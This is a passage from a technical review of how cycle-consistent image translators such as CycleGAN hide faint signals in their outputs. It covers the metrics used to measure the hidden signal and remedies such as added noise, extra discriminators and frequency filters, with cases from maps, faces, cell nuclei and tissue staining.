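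F can hide the signal without any intention to mislead. Its only input is a photograph, so it produces the same map, with the same signal, whether or not a person will look at it.

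## Measuring the hidden signal in other image translators

Chu and colleagues showed that CycleGAN's maps carried a hidden signal, but they had no score for comparing one translator with another. Bashkirova and colleagues devised two scores, applied them to CycleGAN and two other translators, and tried two changes to the training that might suppress the signal. They called hiding the signal a self-adversarial attack because the attacker, F, and its target, G, belong to the same system.

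### Three translators and three sets of images

UNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each collection. Both encoders produce the same kind of compact description, so UNIT turns a photograph into a label map by running it through the photograph encoder and then the label-map decoder. MUNIT splits the description into content, which both collections share, and style, a code of eight numbers specific to one collection. MUNIT's original training had no explicit cycle-consistency loss. Bashkirova and colleagues added one because it helped MUNIT preserve the layout of a scene, so their results apply to the modified version.

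They used three sets of images:

- 10,000 daytime frames from the video game GTA V, with label maps in which each colour stands for a kind of object
- 2,194 aerial photographs with the matching street maps
- pictures of two computer-rendered actors performing the same 20 actions, with the same background, lighting and viewpoint

Every image had a true counterpart in the other collection, but the researchers used these pairs only to test the translators, not to train them.

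In one street scene, CycleGAN mislabelled a car as building and tree, but G, the network that rebuilds the scene from the label map, still reconstructed the car perfectly. G also recovered road textures that the label map did not show. When Bashkirova and colleagues added noise of about 10 levels out of 255 to the label map, G could no longer reconstruct the scene correctly.

### Reconstruction honesty

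The first score compares G's reconstruction before and after the removal of faint colour differences from the map. A label map should contain only a few colours. Suppose buildings are grey with a value of 70, and F has drawn one with values from 68 to 73. Replacing each pixel's colour with the nearest permitted one, or snapping it, sets them all to 70. The map looks the same, but a signal stored in the small differences is gone. With F turning a photograph x into a label map and G turning it back, the score is

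honesty gap = average of (‖G(snapped F(x)) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖)

If the reconstruction made from the original map has an error of 10 and the one made from the snapped map has an error of 35, the gap is 25. If G used only the permitted colours, the gap would be close to zero. Bashkirova and colleagues call the score "reconstruction honesty", but a higher score means a less honest reconstruction, so "honesty gap" is clearer. Their printed formula subtracts the image's counterpart instead of x, which must be a slip because it would compare a photograph with a label map.

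The score can miss some hidden data. For example, F could scatter a few tree-coloured pixels over a building, and snapping would leave them in place. The score can also overstate how much data is hidden, because snapping changes the visible map where F draws a blurred edge with colours halfway between two permitted ones.

### Sensitivity to noise

The second score uses much the same noise test as Chu and colleagues', but squares the changes in G's output:

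S(σ) = average squared difference between G(F(x) + noise) and G(F(x))

Bashkirova and colleagues calculate S at different values of σ, the standard deviation of the noise, and take the area under the curve from σ = 0 to σ = 0.2. A σ of 0.2 is about 25 levels out of 255.

If S rises in a straight line to 1,000 at σ = 0.2, the area is ½ × 0.2 × 1,000 = 100. If S instead reaches 1,000 at σ = 0.08 and stays there, the area is 40 + 120 = 160. The score is therefore higher for a system that weak noise disrupts. But it also depends on the curve's height, which varies with how much the images differ, so scores from different sets of images aren't comparable.

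Bashkirova and colleagues expected the error to grow in proportion to the noise if there was no hidden signal. Strictly, a squared error would grow with the square of the noise. The error for street scenes followed neither pattern. It rose steeply, then levelled off when the noise reached σ = 0.08 to 0.09, or about 10 levels. In Chu and colleagues' test on maps, the error levelled off at about 3 levels.

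### Adding noise during training

The first remedy adds random noise to F's output before G receives it:

noisy cycle-consistency loss = average of ‖G(F(x) + noise) − x‖₁

This adds noise at the same point as HiDDeN's noise layer, which was meant to make a hidden message more durable. Here too, F could learn to write a stronger signal, but the toy model suggests that it would stop storing the detail if the noise were strong enough and the discriminator strict enough.

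Bashkirova and colleagues chose the weakest noise that made the reconstructions lose details such as road texture, which a label map shouldn't contain. The noise had a standard deviation of about 8 levels for street scenes and aerial photographs, and about 13 for the actors.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

The second remedy adds another discriminator, which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction, while the generators learn to fool it. At first sight this seems to encourage hiding data, because a perfect reconstruction would fool the discriminator.

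In *Disentangled Unsupervised Image Translation via Restricted Information Flow*, Usman, Bashkirova and Saenko (2021) explain why it can have the opposite effect. G turns a real label map into a photograph, and F turns that photograph into a new label map of the same scene. If F adds a hidden signal to every map it makes, the new map contains one and the original does not. The guess discriminator can then detect the signal by comparing the two maps, which are otherwise nearly identical.

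Like HiDDeN's discriminator, the guess discriminator can compare two versions of the same picture, which gives it an advantage over CycleGAN's ordinary discriminator.

### Results for street scenes and maps

The table gives the two scores for each system. The last CycleGAN row comes from the published version of Bashkirova and colleagues' paper, which added a test of both remedies together.

| System | Street scenes: honesty gap | Street scenes: sensitivity | Maps: honesty gap | Maps: sensitivity |
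|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 447 | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 251 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 ± 7.4 | 94 | 12.3 ± 4.4 | 222 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 ± 7.0 | 213 | 7.5 ± 2.4 | 235 |
| CycleGAN with both | 6.1 ± 5.9 | 151 | −0.45 ± 2.3 | 238 |
| UNIT | 6.4 ± 11.7 | 362 | 19.6 ± 6.1 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle-consistency loss | 2.5 ± 8.9 | 245 | 21.4 ± 7.9 | 687 |

On street scenes, adding noise during training cut the honesty gap by two thirds and sensitivity by almost four fifths. The smaller honesty gap is better evidence that the signal weakened, because training with noise should directly improve the score for sensitivity to noise, as a reviewer of Bashkirova and colleagues' paper pointed out. If F had only made its signal somewhat stronger, the honesty gap might not have shrunk, since snapping would still remove a pattern of 10 or 15 levels in most areas.

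One example in the published paper supports the same conclusion. After training with noise, G's reconstruction had the road markings in the same place as its output from the real label map, not where they were in the original frame. For this detail at least, G seems to have generated a plausible road instead of recovering the actual one.

The guess discriminator did not remove all of the hidden signal. Reconstructions of street scenes still contained information about road markings that the label map did not show. F also still mislabelled unfamiliar objects. The training frames contained no white and green truck, and when F was given one, it labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building. G produced a rough approximation of the truck.

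The remedies improved the visible translation only slightly. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly, calculated for each kind of object and then averaged so that large areas of road do not dominate the result.

| System | Street scenes | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 21.2% |
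| MUNIT with cycle-consistency loss | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| pix2pix, trained on matched pairs | 40.4% | 30.1% |

On street scenes, the gain from noise closed less than a tenth of the gap with pix2pix. Bashkirova and colleagues do not report the spread of these accuracies, so some of the gains of about one percentage point may come from chance differences between training runs.

Translation from label maps to photographs is harder to score because many photographs fit one label map. The researchers used pix2pix to label each generated photograph and compared the result with pix2pix's labels for the real one. On street scenes, the overlap rose from 0.20 to 0.23 with noise and to 0.21 with the guess discriminator. On maps, it rose from 0.21 to 0.22 with either method.

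According to the published paper, combining the remedies beats each one alone in translation quality and honesty. The combination did give the smallest honesty gaps of any CycleGAN version. On maps, snapping made almost no difference, and the gap was slightly below zero but within the spread. But the combination labelled street scenes no more accurately than the noise remedy alone, and it was more sensitive to noise on both sets of images.

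### Why the two scores disagree

MUNIT had the lowest honesty gap of all the systems on street scenes, but it was more sensitive than any CycleGAN version with a remedy. UNIT's honesty gap was less than a quarter of plain CycleGAN's, while its sensitivity was only a fifth lower. On maps, combining the remedies almost eliminated CycleGAN's honesty gap but reduced its sensitivity by only 5%.

Part of the difficulty is that noise can disrupt G even when nothing is hidden. Bashkirova and colleagues were surprised that UNIT was also highly sensitive to noise on the round trip from label map to photograph and back, where there is much less reason to hide anything.

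A low honesty gap can also mislead. UNIT and MUNIT labelled street scenes badly, yet Bashkirova and colleagues describe the reconstructions from all three systems as almost perfect. If so, much of the information must have survived snapping. It could have been in the wrong labels, because G can still learn what to draw from labels that are consistently wrong. Bashkirova and colleagues report no test of this.

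The ± values are large, and the paper doesn't define them. They are probably standard deviations over the test images, since the supplement plots the scores' distributions. If so, and if UNIT's scores on street scenes follow a bell curve, snapping improved the reconstruction for about three images in ten. The average over 2,500 test frames could still be precise despite this variation.

The remedies also lowered the weight on the cycle-consistency loss. Plain CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in both directions, the versions with a guess discriminator used weights between 1 and 2, and the version with noise used 5 and 3 on street scenes. A lower weight rewards perfect reconstruction less, which reduces the pressure to hide detail even without a guess discriminator. Bashkirova and colleagues tried smaller weights on street scenes without the remedies. They report that the translations became unreliable,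 but they give no honesty or sensitivity scores for that test.

The fairest comparison in the table is CycleGAN with and without noise on maps, because the weights stayed at 10. Noise cut the honesty gap by 44%, from 21.8 to 12.3, but sensitivity fell by only 12%. Sensitivity may have fallen so little because the score includes noise of up to 25 levels, while G had trained with noise of about 8. That can't be the whole explanation, because training with the same amount of noise had a much larger effect on street scenes.

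The reviewer who commented on the noise score called both measures "quite ad-hoc" but sensible, and another doubted that the remedies were new enough. The area chair for Bashkirova and colleagues' paper described them as heuristic. These descriptions are fair because neither remedy guarantees that the signal disappears and neither score measures how many bits it holds.

### Hiding information despite a separate channel

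A later experiment by Usman and colleagues gives clearer evidence for the guess discriminator. Their system, RIFT, combines both remedies with a separate code for whatever appears in only one of the two collections. The code serves a similar purpose to the one in Augmented CycleGAN. A penalty on the code's size and added noise limit how much it can hold. Without this limit, the generator could copy an entire image through the code and ignore the image it was supposed to translate.

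Researchers tested RIFT on two collections of simple computer-generated images, each showing a room with an object in the middle. The object's colour and shape varied in both collections. Its size and the viewing angle varied only in one, and the colours of the floor and walls varied only in the other. To translate an image correctly, the system had to keep the object's colour and shape and take the remaining properties from a second image, called the guide.

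When Usman and colleagues removed the guess discriminator, the codes shrank to zero, but the reconstructions remained perfect. The generator recovered an object's size and the viewing angle when translating an image back, but ignored both properties when given the same guide with a different source image, so they must have been hidden in the translated image.

The training loss explains why the system did not use the code. Storing information there was penalized, while hiding a faint signal in the image added almost nothing to the loss once the guess discriminator was gone. Usman and colleagues still added noise to the translated images in this system, so noise alone was not enough to prevent hiding. They show the failure in example images but give no honesty or sensitivity scores. The experiment still suggests that a separate place for missing detail helps only if using it adds less to the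 loss than hiding the detail in the picture.

### Hiding between images that match one to one

If translators hide data because translation loses information, they should hide little when the two collections are equally detailed. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this with the rendered actors. Each actor's face and clothes stay the same, so G can store them in its weights. Only the pose changes, and a picture of either actor can show it. A translation with no hidden signal could therefore allow a nearly perfect reconstruction.

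They nevertheless concluded that CycleGAN hid information here too. Its sensitivity score was 6.5, compared with 1.1 after training with noise and 2.4 with the guess discriminator. Both methods also improved the translations more than they had on the other images. The mean squared error against the true picture of the second actor fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and to 23.6 with the guess discriminator.

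The evidence for a hidden signal is weaker than it was for maps. Pictures of actors have no fixed set of permitted colours, so there was no honesty gap to calculate, and the conclusion depends mainly on sensitivity to noise. Training with noise directly improves that score. The version trained with the guess discriminator avoids this problem, but it also reduced the weight of the cycle-consistency loss from 10 to 2. A translator trained without that loss would have shown how sensitive these networks are when training does not reward hiding information.

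The actors may not match perfectly either. Usman and colleagues, who used the same collection, note that actors in extreme poses can be so dark that their clothes are hard to make out. A picture of one actor may therefore show slightly less detail than the matching picture of the other, which would leave a small amount to hide.

Another explanation doesn't require any lost information. *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation* (Harley, Wei and colleagues, 2019) points out that training can reduce the reconstruction error either by improving F's translation or by teaching G to undo F's mistakes. If F changes a closed mouth into a smile and G changes it back, the cycle-consistency loss doesn't rise, so nothing pushes F to correct the mouth.

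G must then distinguish a smile that F drew by mistake from a real one, which it should leave unchanged. A faint signal in F's output can make this possible. Harley and colleagues found signs of this in a system trained to translate between headset-camera photographs of a face and computer renderings of the same face. They gave one of its networks a real photograph and a generated one that looked identical. The network rendered the face with a closed mouth from the real photograph and with a wide-open mouth from the generated one.

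The photographs contained lighting and backgrounds that the renderings lacked, so this task involved some lost information. But both kinds of image could show the shape of a mouth, so lost information cannot explain why the system hid the expression.

To test their explanation, Harley and colleagues stopped each network from learning to undo the other's mistakes. In each round trip, they updated only the first network, which received the real image. In their published examples, the translated faces kept their expressions, whereas CycleGAN had changed a closed mouth into a smile or a grimace into a pout. They judged these results by eye. They noticed no difference between the methods on aerial photographs and maps, perhaps because mistakes are harder to see there, or because lost detail matters more than drawing errors.

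Lost information is therefore enough to make F hide data, but it probably isn't required. The cycle-consistency loss rewards F for supplying whatever G cannot get from the visible picture, whether that is a roof that a map can't show or a pose that F drew badly. This would also explain why the actor translations improved so much. Once G could no longer recover the pose from a faint signal, F could reduce the reconstruction error only by drawing the pose correctly.

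## Attempts to remove the hidden signal: faces, cell images and maps

Researchers applying cycle-consistent translators to practical tasks noticed the hidden signal because it caused faults in their results, such as blurred portraits or cells that existed only in the labels. Some tried to block the signal by damaging the translated image during training. Others provided a separate way to pass on the information, so that hiding it had no benefit, and a few found a use for the signal.

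### Wrinkles that disappear and come back

StarGAN, a typical face editor, has a single generator G that takes a portrait x and a requested change Δ, such as adding glasses. During training, G also reverses the change to complete the round trip:

cycle-consistency loss = average of ‖x − G(G(x, Δ), −Δ)‖₁

In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN to add glasses to a portrait. The edit also removed the person's wrinkles and moles. When they used StarGAN to remove the glasses from the edited portrait, almost all the wrinkles and moles came back.

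A portrait with glasses can still show a mole, unlike a map, which has no place for the dots on a roof. The edited portrait is also the picture the user wants, so the missing detail is a fault. The hidden signal also interfered with further editing. When Gao and colleagues requested a different change to an edited portrait, StarGAN tended to return the original portrait whatever the request.

To find out which details G was hiding, the researchers requested no change, so the correct output was the input itself. The first output had visibly wrong hair and wrinkles. A second pass, again with no change requested, gave an almost perfect copy of the original. The two outputs differed mostly in fine detail. This difference shows what the hidden signal restored, but not the faint pattern that carried it.

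One remedy is to penalise G for altering a portrait when the requested change is zero. STGAN, another face editor, does this instead of using a round trip. Gao and colleagues say that STGAN's portraits keep their detail but lack the requested attributes. Their own figures provide little evidence of missing attributes, since STGAN's attribute accuracy was 83.2%, close to the 83.6% of RelGAN, an editor that uses cycle-consistency.

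### Flips, noise and colour changes

Gao and colleagues also tried to damage the signal during training. They applied a random alteration A to the edited portrait before returning it to G, and altered the original in the same way for the comparison:

loss = average of ‖A(x) − G(A(G(x, Δ)), −Δ)‖₁

The table compares four alterations with HifaFace, the final system. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that a trained vision network extracts from generated and real portraits. The last column shows the average difference between the first and second outputs when G receives no requested change. Lower values are better for both measures.

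| Method | FID | Attribute accuracy | Self-reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 5.49 | 95.6% | 0.078 |
| Random noise | 6.06 | 94.4% | 0.122 |
| Colour jitter | 5.15 | 95.9% | 0.059 |
| Rotation, shifting and scaling | 5.34 | 95.8% | 0.071 |
| HifaFace | 4.04 | 97.5% | 0.021 |

G still learned to hide the detail despite flips, colour jitter and geometric changes. A flip moves pixels without changing their values, so a fine pattern survives as a mirror image, which G can learn to read. More generally, a face editor trained with damage can learn a code that survives the damage, as HiDDeN and StegaStamp did.

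Gao and colleagues write that noise reduced the hiding somewhat, but the portraits lacked fine detail and noise had the worst result in every column. Its high self-reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean more hiding, because the error rises if the second pass restores hidden detail or further blurs an already blurred portrait.

A low error can also be misleading. RelGAN scored 0.024, almost as low as HifaFace, but Gao and colleagues describe RelGAN's portraits as lacking detail and full of artefacts. They also give no result for HifaFace without any of its alterations, so their table doesn't show how much each one helped.

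### A direct route for fine detail

HifaFace makes hiding unnecessary by carrying fine detail directly from the input to the output. It relies on the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces two neighbouring values a and b with

(a + b) / √2 and (b − a) / √2

The first is a scaled average and the second is a scaled difference. Applying the transform along both rows and columns produces one coarse version of the image and three sets of differences, which contain edges and texture. HifaFace transforms the features in the early layers of the generator, discards the coarse version and feeds the differences to the matching late layers. The generator then doesn't have to redraw each wrinkle from a compressed description of the face.

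Gao and colleagues added a second discriminator that receives only the differences, so a blurred portrait scores badly even if it looks convincing overall. Removing this discriminator raised the self-reconstruction error from 0.021 to 0.057, and removing the wavelet connection raised it to 0.049.

A test with two edits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that error. Gao and colleagues first made a face smile, then added glasses to the result. In their published examples, only the full system did this satisfactorily. Its first output apparently no longer contained a signal strong enough to restore the original portrait.

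The method suits faces because wrinkles belong in the edited portrait. In a network that turns photographs into maps, the same connection would tend to copy the texture of roofs and trees onto the map.

### Cells that exist only in the labels

Networks that outline cell nuclei in microscope images need training images with every nucleus marked, and marking them takes experts a long time. CycleGAN can provide an unlimited supply of labelled images instead. A program scatters ellipses over a blank image to make a mask, one generator turns the mask into a realistic microscope image, and a second generator turns the image back into a mask.

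In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) found that the labels could be badly wrong. In one case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator rebuilt the original mask almost perfectly. A segmentation network trained on that image and mask would learn to mark nuclei in empty background.

Utz and colleagues point to the discriminator as the cause in this case. An image with a few nuclei missing looks as realistic as a complete one, so the discriminator barely penalizes the first generator for leaving some out. Lost information doesn't explain this case, since a microscope image can show every nucleus in the mask.

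Their remedy applies JPEG's cosine transform to the whole image instead of to small blocks. It sets the highest 50% of frequencies to zero, then converts the result back into pixels. Only the second generator receives this filtered image, for the cycle-consistency loss. The discriminator receives the unfiltered one, so the first generator is still trained to produce realistic texture.

The filter also removes some real detail, such as foci (small structures inside the nuclei). Utz and colleagues argue that the second generator doesn't need foci to outline a nucleus. The finished training images can still contain foci, because the filter acts only on the copy used for the cycle-consistency loss.

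### What the filter achieved

Even with the filter, some nuclei in the original masks were missing from the generated images or had a different shape there. But the rebuilt masks now matched the images, so Utz and colleagues used them as labels instead of the original ellipses. This doesn't help with an ordinary CycleGAN, because its rebuilt masks are nearly copies of the originals.

They compared the filter with two earlier remedies: adding random noise and placing a denoising network between the generators. For each method, they generated images from 1,500 masks, used them to train StarDist, a popular program for outlining nuclei, and tested it on real microscope images. They repeated the whole process three times.

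The table gives the averages for 53 images from the 2018 Data Science Bowl, a public competition. Precision is the share of marked nuclei that are real, recall is the share of real nuclei found, and F1 combines the two. A marked nucleus counts as correct if its overlap with a real one is at least 50% of the area they cover together, or 75% in the last column.

| Remedy | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 at 75% overlap |
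|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Frequency filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The improvement came from precision, as expected after removing labels for nuclei that weren't in the images. StarDist marked far fewer false nuclei but found no more of the real ones. The gain was larger at 75% overlap, where exact outlines matter. Real nuclei aren't perfect ellipses, and the rebuilt masks followed the shapes in the generated images.

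At 50% overlap, the denoising network did as well as the filter, given the variation between runs. But its rebuilt masks still contained some nuclei that were missing from the images, and the network takes much more computation than a cosine transform. Judging by example images, noise seemed to stop the hiding, but it made F1 erratic, with a spread of 37 percentage points over the three runs.

The filter made less difference on a second, more uniform collection of nuclei. F1 rose from 92.1% to 94.1% at 50% overlap and from 77.3% to 85.7% at 75% overlap, but the spread between runs was larger than either gain. Utz and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to simpler images, which led CycleGAN to hide less information.

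### Can a signal survive the filter?

HiDDeN's JPEG-Mask was almost the same operation, but the encoder trained with it learned to store its message in the lower frequencies. A translator trained with a filter could in principle learn to hide its signal there too.

The nuclei filter leaves plenty of room to hide a description of the mask. It keeps 32,768 coefficients in one channel of a 256-by-256 image. By the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, a signal with a typical size of 1 level could store about 7.6 kilobytes in them. The largest masks that Utz and colleagues used had 150 ellipses. Each ellipse takes five numbers to describe its position, length, shape and angle, so at one byte per number the whole mask takes about 750 bytes.

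Low frequencies can also carry a signal without changing the picture much. In *Low-frequency Image Deep Steganography*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder to turn a secret picture into a pattern, which they added to the cover image. They penalised any difference between the pattern and a copy whose high frequencies had been removed by a low-pass filter. This pushed the encoder towards low-frequency patterns. In their main test, the encoded images had a PSNR of 46.6 dB.

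Chen and colleagues then removed frequencies above various cut-offs from the encoded images. They counted a secret as recovered if its correlation with the original was above 0.95. With a cut-off of 20, where the highest frequency along each axis is about 128, the decoder recovered 93.7% of the secrets. If the cut-off is a radius, this filter left only about 2% of the frequencies. With a cut-off of 1, which leaves almost nothing of the picture, the decoder recovered none.

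The system had trained with simulated damage, including low-pass filtering, but even a version trained without damage recovered 99.7% of the secrets after low-pass filtering in a milder test. UDH and HiNet recovered none in that test. Other kinds of damage were more effective. After resizing and cropping, the full system recovered only 18.6% of the secrets in the main test.

These figures show that a low-frequency pattern can survive, but not how much data it can carry. Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the loss term that taught the decoder to return a black image when there was no secret. Its decoder produced the secret even from ordinary photographs with nothing hidden in them, so the picture must have been stored in the decoder's weights. The full system's decoder may also have stored the picture and needed only to recognise a familiar pattern. Rebuilding an unfamiliar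 aerial photograph would take far more information.

The nuclei images therefore had room for a signal, but Utz and colleagues saw no sign of hiding after training with the filter. This is probably because CycleGAN's first generator could reduce the loss without hiding anything, by drawing nuclei that the second generator could read. HiDDeN's encoder had to find another place to hide its random bits because they have no visible form. Aerial photographs would be a harder test for a filter, because a street map can't visibly show the pattern on a roof.

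### A fourth channel for the map

For cases like this, Chu and colleagues proposed letting F store the roof openly in a fourth channel of the map. They also expected this to make CycleGAN harder to attack.

A fourth channel would have ample capacity. At 256 by 256 pixels and 8 bits per pixel, it holds 64 kilobytes, a third of the photograph's uncompressed size and more than a typical JPEG file would need. But a real map has no fourth channel, so a user who wants to turn one into a photograph has to supply the channel, and G has to produce a plausible photograph from it.

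Almahairi and colleagues dealt with this in Augmented CycleGAN by letting users draw the separate code at random. In a translator between male and female faces, for instance, the code might record hair length or style, which the original face doesn't determine.

Giving a translator a separate route for information doesn't guarantee that it will stop hiding information. RIFT had such a route, but still hid information when Usman and colleagues removed its guess discriminator. The fourth channel would also need a limit, like the one on RIFT's code, or F could copy the whole photograph into it.

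### Invented place names and tumours

An aerial photograph doesn't show place names, so when CycleGAN turns a map into a photograph and back, it hides the names in the photograph and restores them in the new map. When it starts from a photograph, there are no names to restore. But the discriminator has learned that real maps contain names, so F, the generator that turns photographs into maps, adds made-up names.

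In 2024, Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *StegoGAN*, used the hiding in the first direction to stop the invention in the second. They divided each generator into two halves. The first half of G turns a map into a set of features, z. A small network M then gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart in a photograph:

features without a counterpart = M(z) × z

features with a counterpart = (1 − M(z)) × z

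The second half of G draws the photograph from the features that have a counterpart. Wu and colleagues add faint noise to the photograph to disrupt any hidden signal. F then rebuilds the map from the noisy photograph and the features without a counterpart, so the place names reach the rebuilt map without passing through the photograph.

When F turns a real photograph into a map during training, it produces two versions. One includes features without a counterpart, borrowed from a real map, and goes to the discriminator. The borrowed features supply the names that the discriminator has learned to associate with real maps, so F gains nothing by generating its own. The other version, which users receive after training, leaves them out. A further loss term pushes the two versions to match outside the areas that M marks.

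M could assign everything to the separate route, so Wu and colleagues penalise high scores. Without this penalty, FID on street maps rose from 77 to 271. The generators presumably passed most of the map through the separate route and learned much less about drawing maps from photographs.

They tested StegoGAN on three tasks in which the training photographs or scans lacked something that the target images had:

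- On French maps with place names, 74.8% of StegoGAN's pixels were within 5 levels of the correct colour, against 57.6% for CycleGAN.
- On Google maps, StegoGAN drew no false highways, even when 65% of the training maps contained them. All the other methods drew more as that share rose.
- On brain scans, they translated one type of MRI scan into another. All the source scans were healthy, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. A tumour detector found false tumours in 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels with StegoGAN, against 21.9 with CycleGAN and 15.1 with the next best method.

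The 335 scans in the brain test were all healthy, so the test measured false tumours but not whether StegoGAN would preserve a real one. A hospital would need to know that StegoGAN didn't erase real tumours, because the model's training treated tumours as features without a counterpart.

M's scores were also imprecise. On the French maps, the areas it marked covered 81% of the place-name pixels, but only 26% of the marked pixels belonged to place names. It also marked rivers and highways, whose appearance varies. Dividing the generators at a later layer made the marked areas match the names better but made the maps less accurate. Wu and colleagues accept that deciding what has a counterpart is partly subjective, and that users have to tune the penalty for each task.

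The StegoGAN paper says that faint noise is typically enough to prevent hiding. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, and with those of Usman and colleagues, whose translator kept hiding information despite added noise. Noise may work better in StegoGAN because the names on the maps have another route through the network.

Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier system, StegAnomaly, that makes use of hidden information. It learns to translate healthy brain scans into simpler images and back. Filtering out the high frequencies in the simpler images removes the hidden signal, and errors in the rebuilt scan then reveal abnormal structures.

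### Virtual staining and newer translators

Pathologists stain slices of tissue to make particular structures visible. Virtual staining uses an image translator to predict how a slice would look with a different stain, although the original stain may not show the structures that the new one would reveal. In *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings*, Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues (2021) asked how CycleGAN could place markers that were absent from the original image. They found that the hidden noise appeared to encode features specific to each stain, and proposed using it to create varied training images.

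*CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer*, a 2022 study, warns that judging such images by eye may be misleading. It compared several architectures and found that their results looked appealing but differed from one another and from real samples.

Kidney researchers tried something close to the fourth channel in *Improving unsupervised stain-to-stain translation using self-supervision and meta-learning* (2022), where they added extra channels to CycleGAN. As a separate improvement, they added a network that had already learned to outline kidney structures.

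The standard design, with two generators and two discriminators, is still in use, as in the recent study *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue*. *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026) objects that cycle-consistency implies a strict one-to-one match between the two kinds of image, an assumption that often fails when tissue images correspond only loosely.

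A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured the hidden signal in newer translators, including those based on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Some of these still use a round trip. For example, *CycleDiff* (2025) describes a diffusion system with two translation networks and a cycle-consistency loss. Another loss term compares the original and its reconstruction using features from a trained vision network, so it also rewards recovering fine detail. These losses create an incentive to hide information, but it is unknown whether CycleDiff does so. A simple first test would be to add faint noise between its two networks, as Chu and colleagues did with CycleGAN.
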